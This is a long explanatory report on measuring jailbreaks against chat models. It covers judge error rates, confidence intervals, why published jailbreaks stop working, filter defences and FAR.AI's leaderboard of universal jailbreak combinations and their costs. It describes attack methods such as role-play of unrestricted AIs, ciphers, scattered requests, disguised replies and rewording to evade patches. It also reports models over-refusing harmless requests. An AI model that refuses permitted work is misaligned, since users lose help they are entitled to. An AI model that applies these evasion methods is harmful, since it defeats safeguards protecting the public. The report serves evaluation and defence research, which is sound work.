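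A judge's error rates on one model may also be wrong for another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical models that both have a true success rate of 50 per cent. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes, so it reports success rates of 60 and 46 per cent. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a type of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

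*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can then make a comparison worse. In one case study, language models judged Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. For one judge, TPR minus FPR was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models favoured the wrong one with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model. Chouldechova and colleagues also call for separate checks on each type of jailbreak, because some produce odd replies that are hard for judges to score.

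### Reporting uncertainty

A margin of error should account for uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates as well as the number of attempts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that does both. If the tester in the invented example estimated the judge's error rates from 100 successes and 200 failures that people had graded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the corrected rate would run from zero to about 7 per cent. If the tester knew the error rates exactly, it would run from about 1.6 to 5.5 per cent.

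Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because nearly all the attempts are failures. Having people grade more failures would narrow the interval much faster than having them grade more successes. Lee and colleagues suggest grading a small pilot sample first to find out which kind of reply needs more grading.

Their formula treats the attempts as unrelated, but 50 attempts with the same template tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose human graders found 40 successes among all 1,000 replies, an ASR of 4 per cent. All 40 might come from one template, which worked on 40 of its 50 requests (80 per cent), while the other 19 never worked. That template would count as universal under the 75 per cent threshold that Timm and colleagues used. The average alone would hide this jailbreak, so the report should give the rate for each template and each category of request.

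The usual margin of error treats the 1,000 attempts in this example as independent, which gives a misleading interval of about 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. A cluster bootstrap accounts for the grouping by drawing whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculating the rate each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used this method with papers as the groups. It also redrew the judge's error rates in each of 10,000 rounds, so the final interval included uncertainty from both the sampling of papers and the judge's error rates.

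A jailbreak tester can resample templates in the same way. In the invented example, some draws of 20 templates would leave out the strong one and others would include it two or three times, which gives an interval from zero to about 12 per cent. With only 20 templates, the tester knows much less about other templates of the same kind than about the 20 tested.

### Comparing jailbreaks with plain requests

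MLCommons tested 39 text models for v0.5, a draft of its AILuminate Jailbreak Benchmark, using 1,200 prompts in 12 hazard categories. It measured each model's Resilience Gap, the fall in its share of safe replies under attack. The average safety score fell by 19.81 per cent under attack, and 35 models received a lower grade. MLCommons reports in its overview that none of the 39 scored as well under attack as it did normally, but four kept their grades because each grade covers a range of scores.

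The draft's judge had a "false safe" rate of 17.1 per cent and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7 per cent, which MLCommons said were not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. If these are the shares of unsafe and safe replies that the judge misclassified, and if they stayed the same under attack, the measured gap would be only about 53 per cent of the true one. If the attacks changed the error rates, the measured gap could be too large or too small. MLCommons also kept the models anonymous, so the result describes only the group and can't be used to choose between two products.

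### Harmless twins and over-refusal

A model can have a low attack success rate because it declines harmless requests as well, a problem called over-refusal. JailbreakBench's harmless counterparts test for this on a small scale. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of its 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime with a harmless prompt on the same subject.

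For each adversarial prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous reply would contain. Three language models answered the questions for each reply, and the majority answer counted. The average risk score is the average percentage of questions answered "yes", so it measures how much harmful content the replies contained, not the attack success rate (ASR). The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless twin prompts that the model refused. The table gives the results for five of the 26 models.

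| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best risk score of the 26 models, but it refused 109 of the 500 harmless requests, while OpenAI's o1 refused 26. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore have come from avoiding whole subjects rather than recognising harmful intent. DeepSeek-R1 almost never refused a harmless request, but it also refused few harmful ones. The models rank very differently on risk than on refusals of harmless requests.

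The paired prompts can't remove every source of unfairness. Knight and colleagues developed the adversarial prompts by trying them on existing models, which can put those models at a disadvantage. To limit this, they divided the work about equally among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a group of other developers. The test also uses only single messages, so it can't measure whether a model would comply with a harmful request over a longer conversation.

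In a test with templates, the tester can also put a harmful request's harmless twin into the same template. If the service refuses both, but answers the harmless twin without the template, a safeguard is probably reacting to the template rather than the request. The harmful request might then get through in a different template.

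## Why published jailbreaks stop working

Decay is the decline over time in how often a fixed set of jailbreaks succeeds against a provider's current models. The set has to stay fixed because adding new jailbreaks could hide the failure of old ones. Decay is measured on current models because a downloaded copy of an old model never changes, so a jailbreak that worked on it in 2023 still works today.

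### Four causes

The easiest way to stop a known jailbreak is to block its exact text. The provider adds the jailbreak, or a distinctive phrase from it, to a list and rejects any message that contains a match. This affects few other users, but a small change in wording may get past the filter.

A provider can instead train a filter, or the chat model itself, on the whole class of jailbreaks that a published one belongs to, such as role-play of an unrestricted AI system. This can stop jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet, but it can also block similar-looking harmless messages from novelists and game players.

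Replacing the model may stop a jailbreak from working even if nobody at the company has seen it. The new model was trained differently, so a prompt that exploited a quirk of the old one may have no effect.

The provider can also suspend the accounts that use a jailbreak. The jailbreak may still work for everyone else, but the suspension will look like decay if the tester records every unanswered attempt as a failure.

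The table lists signs that help to tell the causes apart.

| What the provider did | What the tester sees | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the exact text | The original always fails | A lightly reworded copy still works |
| Trained on the whole class | Reworded copies and similar jailbreaks fail too | Unrelated jailbreaks work as before |
| Replaced the model | Results change for many unrelated jailbreaks, sometimes for the better | The old version, if still on sale, gives the old results |
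| Suspended the account | Every message fails, even an ordinary question | The log shows account errors |

None of these checks is conclusive, because a provider may launch a new model and a retrained filter on the same day.

### From a few examples to a wider block

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a provider could defend itself after seeing very few examples of a new attack. It used six attack strategies, including ciphers and long conversations that drift towards a forbidden subject, and gave the defence one successful jailbreak for each.

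A language model summarised the strategy behind the example and wrote similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per strategy. The researchers call this proliferation. They mixed the results with harmless messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and fine-tuned an input filter on the mixture. They then set the filter's threshold so that it would refuse about as many harmless messages as before.

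Averaged over three chat models, the retrained filter cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6 per cent when they used the same strategies and by 93.6 per cent when they used variants it had not seen. An attack that used to succeed half the time would then succeed on about 0.2 per cent of attempts, or 3.2 per cent if it used one of the variants. Much of the improvement came from proliferation. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was 12 per cent when the filter trained on the single examples alone and about 1.3 per cent when it trained on the full set of generated examples.

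Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns for a simple matching program. With one example per strategy, the program reduced jailbreak success on the same strategies more than 15-fold, but it did much worse on the variants. Text matching is therefore a reasonable stopgap against people who paste in a published jailbreak, but a weak defence against people who edit it first.

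The experiment probably overstates how well the defence works. The researchers chose the variants in advance, and nobody attacked the retrained filter with knowledge of how it worked. They also assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which doesn't help if a single answer is enough to cause serious harm. The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless messages than the original, but its training and its test both used WildChat data, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the good result.

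### The cost in refused requests

Jailbreaks make up a small part of a provider's traffic, so even a very accurate filter may mostly block harmless messages. If a service received a million messages a day and 100 were jailbreaks, a filter that caught all 100 and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the rest would also block about 1,000 harmless messages. Only one in 11 flagged messages would be a jailbreak.

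*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Anthropic's own filters, which screen for dangerous chemistry. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies two classes of attack that get past classifier-based defences. One scatters a forbidden request through harmless-looking material. The other gets the model to disguise its reply so that an output filter without access to the request doesn't flag it. The paper's remedy is a classifier that checks each reply together with its prompt.

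Red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new system's rate was about half as high, but the difference could be due to chance, because at the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up only about four weaknesses.

The new classifier needed about 50 per cent more computing power than the old pair of filters. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by running a lightweight first check on every exchange and sending only suspicious ones to a more computationally demanding classifier. In the final version, the first check reuses calculations the chat model has already made while writing its reply. This system uses less than a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic in a trial run alongside the live service.

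At the newer rate of 0.05 per cent, a million exchanges would produce 500 flags, while the older rate of 0.38 per cent would mean 3,800 extra refusals. The comparison is rough because the older figure comes from a sample of conversations and the newer one from a trial, and they count different things. Both may include some messages that deserved a refusal.

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no red-teamer found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight target questions in full detail. Experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Stronger filters can therefore stop most published jailbreaks from working, though skilled attackers may still find ways past them.

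### How a filter goes out of date

A filter that stays the same gradually becomes less effective because users invent new jailbreaks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of Jailbreak Chat, where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers drew ten a day, favouring those with many votes or quickly rising votes, to imitate what people were probably using at the time. They added 900 from Shen and colleagues' collection, which they had checked by hand.

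One detector was trained on the first month of data and then not updated. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent, with the detector set to flag 0.1 per cent of harmless messages.

The detector missed more jailbreaks because those in circulation had changed since its training. Piet and colleagues did not rerun the early jailbreaks on newer chat models, so their figure doesn't measure how fast an old collection loses its effect. The result does explain why providers keep retraining their filters, which is one reason published jailbreaks stop working.

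Retraining a large chat model is slow and expensive, and Piet and colleagues write that its safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks. A separate jailbreak detector is much easier to update. They retrained theirs every week on its own classifications of the previous week's messages, with no new human labels. Over the whole period it missed 0.3 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 4.2 per cent for the detector they didn't retrain. Having people label every message would have produced the same result.

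The method depends on attacks changing gradually. The weekly detector caught only 10 and 14 per cent of successful attacks from two automated methods that were absent from its training data. A monitor based on a jailbreak's effects caught 51 and 79 per cent of the same attacks. If a reply seems harmful, this monitor removes the request from the user's message, inserts ten other harmful requests in turn and counts how many kinds of harmful reply come back.

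These percentages come from simulated traffic and from attackers who did not try to evade the detector. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on only about 20 false alarms, or 0.1 per cent of 19,650 harmless messages.

### Measuring decay

To measure decay, a tester runs one dated set of jailbreaks against each new version of the service, keeping the test requests, system prompt, settings, number of tries and judge the same. If a better judge becomes available, the tester should use it to regrade all the stored replies. The tester has to test each version when it appears, since the provider may withdraw it later.

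An old model version that is still available makes a useful control. Suppose a set of jailbreaks worked on it in March but fails in November. If the provider's version label is accurate, the model is the same, so something around it must have changed, such as a filter or the status of the account.

Each run should also include the same requests without the jailbreak templates, along with their harmless counterparts. If the plain requests now fail more often too, the provider may have become stricter about the subject without changing how the model handles the templates.

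The simplest model of decay assumes that each update stops the same fraction *q* of the jailbreaks still working and that none of them ever recovers. The share left after *k* updates is then

*S*(*k*) = (1 − *q*)^*k*.

In an invented example, 100 jailbreaks work at the start and each update stops 30 per cent of those still working. The number left is 70 after one update, 49 after two, 34 after three and 24 after four. The half-life, meaning the number of updates it takes to stop half the set, is

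ln(0.5) / ln(0.7) ≈ 1.9,

or about two updates. If the provider updates its service every two months, half the set is gone in about four months. If it does so every two weeks, half is gone within a month. A report on decay should therefore give the dates as well as the number of updates.

Random variation in a model's replies can make jailbreaks appear to stop working when nothing has changed. Suppose a tester runs 100 jailbreaks once each, and each has a 50 per cent chance of working on any try. About 50 will succeed. If the tester keeps only those and retests them after an update, about 25 will succeed, even if the update had no effect. Testers can avoid this error by rerunning the chosen jailbreaks before the update and using the second result as the baseline.

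### GPT-3.5 in 2023

Shen and colleagues ran the same jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5 from different dates. The table shows the percentage attack success rates for plain requests, the 55 jailbreaks from the large clusters, and the 129 from smaller ones.

| Version | Plain requests | Large clusters | Smaller clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 61.4 |
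| 6 November 2023 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 16.2 |

Success rates barely changed between March and June, but by November, 39 of the 55 jailbreaks from the large clusters had success rates below 10 per cent. The model was no stricter about plain requests, so OpenAI seems to have targeted the jailbreak templates. In November, a request was much less likely to get an answer with a popular jailbreak added than without one.

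The researchers then put harmless questions, such as a simple sum, into the templates that had stopped working, and the model refused those as well. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. However, when the researchers reworded the jailbreaks automatically, the average success rate rose from 10 per cent to between 27 and 39 per cent, depending on the method. The best single jailbreak's rate rose from 48 to as much as 86 per cent. It usually took several rewordings to beat the original's success rate, so the extra tries may account for some of the gain. Three jailbreaks from the smaller clusters still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time without rewording.

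Of the studies discussed here, this one gives the most direct evidence that jailbreaks become less effective, because the jailbreaks and requests stayed the same while the model version changed. But it covers only one product over eight months. OpenAI may also have learned of some of these jailbreaks from the study, since the researchers reported their findings to the company and the first version of the paper came out between the second and third model versions.

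### Why real decay is uneven

The half-life formula fits these results badly. The large clusters' rate fell from 68.5 to 10.3 per cent over two updates. If each update had cut the rate by the same proportion, about 61 per cent, it would have been about 27 per cent for the June version, but it was 67 per cent. A tester who had stopped in June would have concluded that published jailbreaks hardly decay.

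Sudden drops are likely when many jailbreaks in a set share a template, because one new block can stop them all at once. When a set mixes fragile jailbreaks with durable ones, losses are fast at first and then slow down. Suppose half the set loses 50 per cent of its working members at each update and the other half loses 10 per cent. The first update stops 30 per cent of the set, as in the invented example above. But after four updates 36 per cent still work, compared with 24 per cent in that example, because most of the survivors are durable.

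How quickly a jailbreak stops working also depends on the subject of the request and the company, so a half-life measured on one company's service is a poor guide to another's. *State of Jailbreaks*, from FAR.AI, reports that companies have put dedicated effort into defending their models against a subset of harmful requests. The same template may therefore fail for a weapons question and still work for an abusive joke. Results can differ even among the most dangerous subjects, as they did between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. FAR.AI also found that breaking one provider's latest model might take about 30 minutes and another's about five hours.

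### Jailbreaks that work again

Old jailbreaks can start working again after an update. A provider may relax a filter that annoyed too many users, or launch a new model whose training no longer covers an old trick. A more capable model may also follow instructions too complicated for its predecessor. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 often couldn't decode ciphers, for example, but the same attack might succeed on a stronger model with the same safeguards.

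Even a small rate of recovery changes the long-term picture. Let *w* be the share of the set that works now, and suppose that each update also revives a fraction *r* of the jailbreaks that had stopped. The share after the next update is

(1 − *q*)*w* + *r*(1 − *w*).

With repeated updates, this share approaches *r* / (*q* + *r*) rather than zero. If *q* is 30 per cent and *r* is 5 per cent, about 30 per cent of the set works after four updates, and the share eventually levels off at about 14 per cent. A tester who drops each jailbreak the first time it fails would miss any that later start working again, so every run should include the whole set.

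It is unclear how often recoveries happen in practice. Shen and colleagues' averages only went down, but they covered three versions of one model, which is too few to rule out recoveries elsewhere.

### Newer models and ordinary conversations

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models. They tried 11 published jailbreak methods with 60 harmful questions on four Llama and eight GPT models. The attack success rate was generally lower for newer models, most clearly within a single family.

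The trend is consistent with decay, but other differences between the models could also explain it. A newer model may differ from an older one in size as well as safety training. Huang and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes had lower success rates because they lost track of complicated jailbreaks and gave muddled answers. Ordering the models by date also can't show whether a provider had reacted to these 11 methods or had improved its safeguards in general.

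Their judge was a small model that agreed with human labels on 95 per cent of 330 test replies. It scored some methods far below the rates in their original papers, often because the jailbreak had changed the request so much that the tested model answered a different question. Part of the drop from the published rates therefore came from stricter grading.

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analyzed more than 2.2 million real conversations from six public datasets. Software scored each message for toxicity from 0 to 1. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's messages scored above 0.5, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's did. There were 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures.

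Only WildChat covered enough time to show a trend. The toxicity of the model's replies dropped in June 2023 and stayed lower, apart from a small rise in the last month, while users' messages were about as toxic as before. The June drop was a small effect, with a Cliff's delta of −0.217 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means the two groups overlap completely. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop and the later rise to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

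The study is weak evidence on decay because of how it defines a jailbreak. Under its definition, a user who swears at the model and gets an insult back is a jailbreaker, but someone who politely obtains a recipe for a nerve agent may not be. The conversations also changed from month to month, so the study did not track a fixed set. These problems may explain why it shows an improvement in June 2023, even though Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks worked almost as well then as in March. The June updates could have made the models' language milder in ordinary chats without stopping the jailbreaks.

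### How long a fix takes

Providers publish little about how long they take to fix a reported jailbreak. In August 2026, an article in AI Frontiers described their response times as opaque to policymakers and the public, and called for an independent body to publish the time to fix for each model. Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the article, had reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

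Companies and researchers also disagree about how quickly jailbreaks can be fixed. An article in AI Frontiers reports Google's position that fixing such issues takes long-term work across several disciplines. The article argues that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, as Peng and colleagues found on their benchmark. The two positions partly address different problems. Retraining a filter against a known class can be quick, but making a model resist unseen attacks remains an unsolved problem. Even for a known class, the benchmark leaves out the time a company needs to read the report, confirm it, check the new filter for wrong refusals and release it.

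Ordinary software gives a rough comparison. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) covers 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports of security flaws to software vendors. For flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The programme gives vendors 120 days, which probably explains much of this consistency. An AI provider could be faster because it runs its filters on its own systems and doesn't have to wait for customers to install anything. But without a comparable deadline, it may feel less pressure to act.

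An outsider can estimate how long a developer takes to fix a reported jailbreak by rerunning it at regular intervals. Weekly tests would date the change to within a week if the tester repeats each attempt enough times to distinguish a fix from chance failures.

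## What a low score on known jailbreaks shows

A tester who runs a published collection against a chat model and records few successes may conclude that the model is robust. Written out, the argument is:

1. The model resists the known jailbreaks in the collection.
2. Unknown jailbreaks resemble the known ones.
3. So the model is robust against unknown jailbreaks too.

The test supports only the first line. The claim of resemblance is an assumption, the same one anyone makes when drawing conclusions about a population from a sample. It holds as long as nothing has changed the sample without also changing the rest of the population. But providers read the same forums and papers as the people who compile collections, and can patch the particular texts they find there. Those texts then fail because they are in the sample, and their failure is little evidence about jailbreaks the provider has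 never seen.

A low score on known jailbreaks shows little, and it shows even less if the provider blocked the exact texts instead of training a filter on the whole class of attacks. The success rate alone doesn't show which the provider did. The resilience gap that MLCommons measures has the same weakness, because a provider that learned the benchmark's attacks could narrow the gap by blocking them.

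Models with downloadable weights are a partial exception. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, notes that a developer cannot patch copies it has already released. If such a copy resists jailbreaks that appeared after its release, the resistance is real. This doesn't apply when a company hosts the model behind its own filters.

### An old set and a new set

A low score on known jailbreaks can be misleading. In a hypothetical comparison, a tester runs an old set of jailbreaks on two versions of a model, then gathers a new set from the same forums and runs it on the newer version.

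| Set | Success rate on older version | Success rate on newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Old set | 40% | 5% |
| New set | Not tested | 38% |

Someone with only the old set of jailbreaks would report that the newer version is eight times as resistant as the older one, but in tests with the new set, the jailbreaks people share now work about as well against the newer version as earlier jailbreaks did against the older one.

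If the new set also scored about 40 per cent on the older version (the empty cell), the provider had probably patched the old texts and changed little else. If it scored 80 per cent, the newer version stops more than half of the jailbreaks that would have got past the older one, and users have responded by writing stronger jailbreaks. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to run the new set on the older version before the provider withdraws that version.

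The success rate also doesn't measure how hard the jailbreaks were to find. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute reports that the time his team needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Because people mostly share the attempts that worked, a forum collection's success rate could still be high even if each success took 40 times as long.

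### Failing says more than passing

Defenders of static tests can accept all this and still argue that the tests are useful as a minimum standard. A model that fails on jailbreaks anyone can download has a problem, regardless of what passing would have shown.

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, makes the asymmetry clear. Suppose a tester starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to be robust or weak. A robust model would pass an old public test 95 per cent of the time. A weak model would pass it 80 per cent of the time, because its provider patches whatever appears in public. After a pass, the probability that the model is robust is

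0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54,

which is barely more than the tester believed at the start. After a failure, it is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20.

A pass is more informative if weak models rarely pass. If only 20 per cent of them passed, a pass would raise the probability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 0.83. The tester therefore needs attacks that are easy to obtain but that providers probably haven't blocked word for word.

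### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched on 29 July 2026, is the most thorough attempt to build a static test of this kind. FAR.AI published it with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a set of attacks that a leading model should withstand because other developers already defend against them in live products. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI deliberately didn't make the test as hard as possible.

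Timm and colleagues started from more than 60 techniques, mostly from public sources, which they adapted to avoid patches against the exact texts. Their software then put the techniques together in 1,000 random combinations and another 500 specified by an experienced red-teamer.

The full test set had 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical content without stating a purpose, and the other half made the harmful purpose plain. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least four. The remaining combinations then had to work on half of 24 new requests, and finally on at least 75 per cent of all 72. A combination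 that passed the last stage in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

FAR.AI gave the counts in a press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

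The expert's combinations were far more likely to work. On Grok 4.5, 77 per cent of them were universal, compared with 6.3 per cent of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46 and 1.8 per cent. A tester who picks techniques at random may therefore greatly underestimate what a skilled person could do with them.

Repeating the plain requests doesn't explain these results. When the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave real help at least once on 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none.

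Biology was different from the other domains. No combination was universal for biological requests on any of the four models, including the two weak ones. SpaceXAI's and Google's services blocked more than 80 per cent of the plain biological requests before the model produced any text, but none of the plain cyber or explosives requests. This suggests that the two companies had biology filters that they hadn't extended to the other subjects. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that $58 bought an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, which is more than these results support.

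The same explanation fits the earlier comparison with Grok 4.3, in which the newer model was better defended only against biological requests. Davies likewise found that a model's general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

The leaderboard is good evidence that static tests can set a useful minimum standard. Two of the four companies failed on adapted public material, but the other two passed, so the standard was achievable. A score of zero here is also more informative than a zero on a 2023 collection, because the providers had probably never seen these exact combinations.

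### What the dollar figures measure

FAR.AI also estimated how much an attacker using its software would pay in API charges to find one universal jailbreak. Its main estimates were about $58 for Grok 4.5, $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than $14,200 for the other two models. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $24 for cyber requests alone.

The technical report gives the reasoning behind a more detailed estimate. Approximately,

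cost = price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination.

The imagined attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and confirms the rest with about 100 attempts. The calculation also discounts near-duplicates, because ten variations on one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas do. By this method, a universal jailbreak would cost between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skipping the quick screening would raise the cost for Grok 4.5 to between $719 and $954. These ranges exclude biology.

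The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, but the ranking of the domains is less certain. Cyber was the cheapest domain in which to jailbreak Grok 4.5 in the headline figures, but the most expensive of the four in the detailed figures. The headline figures may come from a simpler average that the researchers also describe, total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found.

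The $14,200 figure comes from a statistical rule for samples without any successes, because nobody found a jailbreak to price. If a share *p* of all possible random combinations is universal, the chance that 1,000 independent draws all fail is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three combinations in 1,000 are universal, in which case an attacker would have to try more than 330 on average to find one.

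This minimum cost depends on how much FAR.AI tested. If it had tried twice as many combinations and still found nothing, the minimum would have roughly doubled for the same models. The detailed estimates give the same $14,200 for biological requests on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold gap in security thus compares an estimated cost with a minimum set by the amount of testing, so the true gap could be much larger.

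The 95 per cent confidence also applies only to combinations of the same techniques. An attacker with a different technique might succeed on the first day. FAR.AI accepts this and calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It says the dollar figures are based on an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

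### How reliable the counts are

An automated judge using GPT-5.4 mini rated how far each reply complied with the request, how relevant it was and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A reply had to reach a threshold on all three ratings to count as a success.

Members of FAR.AI's red team checked 600 replies by hand, and the judge initially agreed with them on 86 per cent. After a second look at the 84 disagreements, agreement rose to 89.0 per cent. By the revised labels, the judge wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the failures and missed 23.6 per cent of the successes. Because only the disagreements were rechecked, agreement could rise but not fall, so the final figures may somewhat overstate the judge's accuracy.

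A judge that misses so many successes makes the 75 per cent threshold stricter than it looks. With these error rates, a jailbreak that really worked on 90 per cent of requests would score only about 69 per cent on average:

0.764 × 0.90 + 0.023 × 0.10 ≈ 0.69.

A jailbreak would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests to reach an average score of 75. The published counts of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore probably too low by the 75 per cent definition.

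The zeros are harder to check. The human-graded sample had 100 replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The graders at first marked five of GPT-5.5's replies as successes that the judge had missed, but reclassified all five as failures on a second look. That left no successful jailbreaks of an Anthropic or OpenAI model in the sample, so it can't show how often the judge misses one. The ranking probably still holds, given the hundreds of successful jailbreaks of the models they are compared with, but the judge may have missed some jailbreaks of the models that scored zero.

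The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They also tested only text conversations through the API, so the results don't cover models that act as agents with tools.

### Keeping a test informative

FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its report before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses. That was useful for safety, but the same combinations will now be a poorer test of the companies' next models. FAR.AI promised to add new models as they appear and to raise the standard over time. The July results do not cover the models these companies have released since.

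One remedy is to keep collecting new attacks. Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, does this through public competitions. According to Gray Swan (2026), more than 23,000 people have taken part, and the company uses their attacks to develop its benchmarks. The company also runs private evaluations for AI developers, but says it funds the public ones itself and keeps full control of the findings.

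When the attacks in a test change, scores from different dates may no longer be comparable. The security company F5 publishes a monthly index, CASI, on which a higher score means a more secure model. F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 in the July 2026 edition. In August, it gave the same model 70.28 and its successor, Grok 4.5, 45.20. Grok 4.5 therefore scored about 25 points lower than Grok 4.3 in the August edition, but someone who compared its score with Grok 4.3's July score would have concluded that security had risen by about 29 points.

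The scores alone don't show whether Grok 4.3's score jumped because SpaceXAI changed its safeguards, because F5 changed its test, or both. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* puts Grok 4.7 third with 93.31, which suggests that FAR.AI's July findings on Grok may be out of date, but that score could also reflect a change in the test. Testers can reduce the problem by running the old and new attacks on the same models in the month they switch. The difference between the two sets of scores then shows how much of a change comes from the new attacks.

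Rewriting known jailbreaks takes less work than finding new ones. It can reveal that a patch blocks only the original wording, as Shen and colleagues' reworded jailbreaks did. But rewriting can also stop a jailbreak from working, and a low score would then reflect the tester's editing. To check for this, the tester can run both versions on a downloadable model that complied with the originals. If the rewritten versions fail there too, they aren't useful for testing other models.

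A tester can also keep some items private, so that developers can't train on them. The 500 adversarial prompts that Knight and colleagues published belong to a larger set of about 1,010, and Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, uses both public and private prompts for its leaderboard. If a model did much better on the public prompts than on private ones of similar difficulty, its developer had probably trained on the public prompts or patched against them. All the items in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* are private.

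Outsiders can't rerun a private test or look for bad requests in it, so they have to trust the organisation that wrote it. A full run on a hosted model also shows all the items to the provider, whose logs may keep them, though the set stays secret from the public and rival companies. To measure the next version fairly, a tester could hold some items back from each run.

Some organisations retire tests. Scale AI's earlier benchmark, *Adversarial Robustness*, used 1,000 human-written prompts, and the company has marked it as deprecated as of January 2025. An expiry date helps readers avoid treating an old set as evidence about a new model. This works best if the tester announces the date beforehand, or a criterion such as every leading model scoring below 2 per cent. Otherwise, a company could retire a test just when it began to give awkward results. Retired sets should stay available because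 researchers need a fixed set to measure decay, even when it is no longer useful for measuring robustness.

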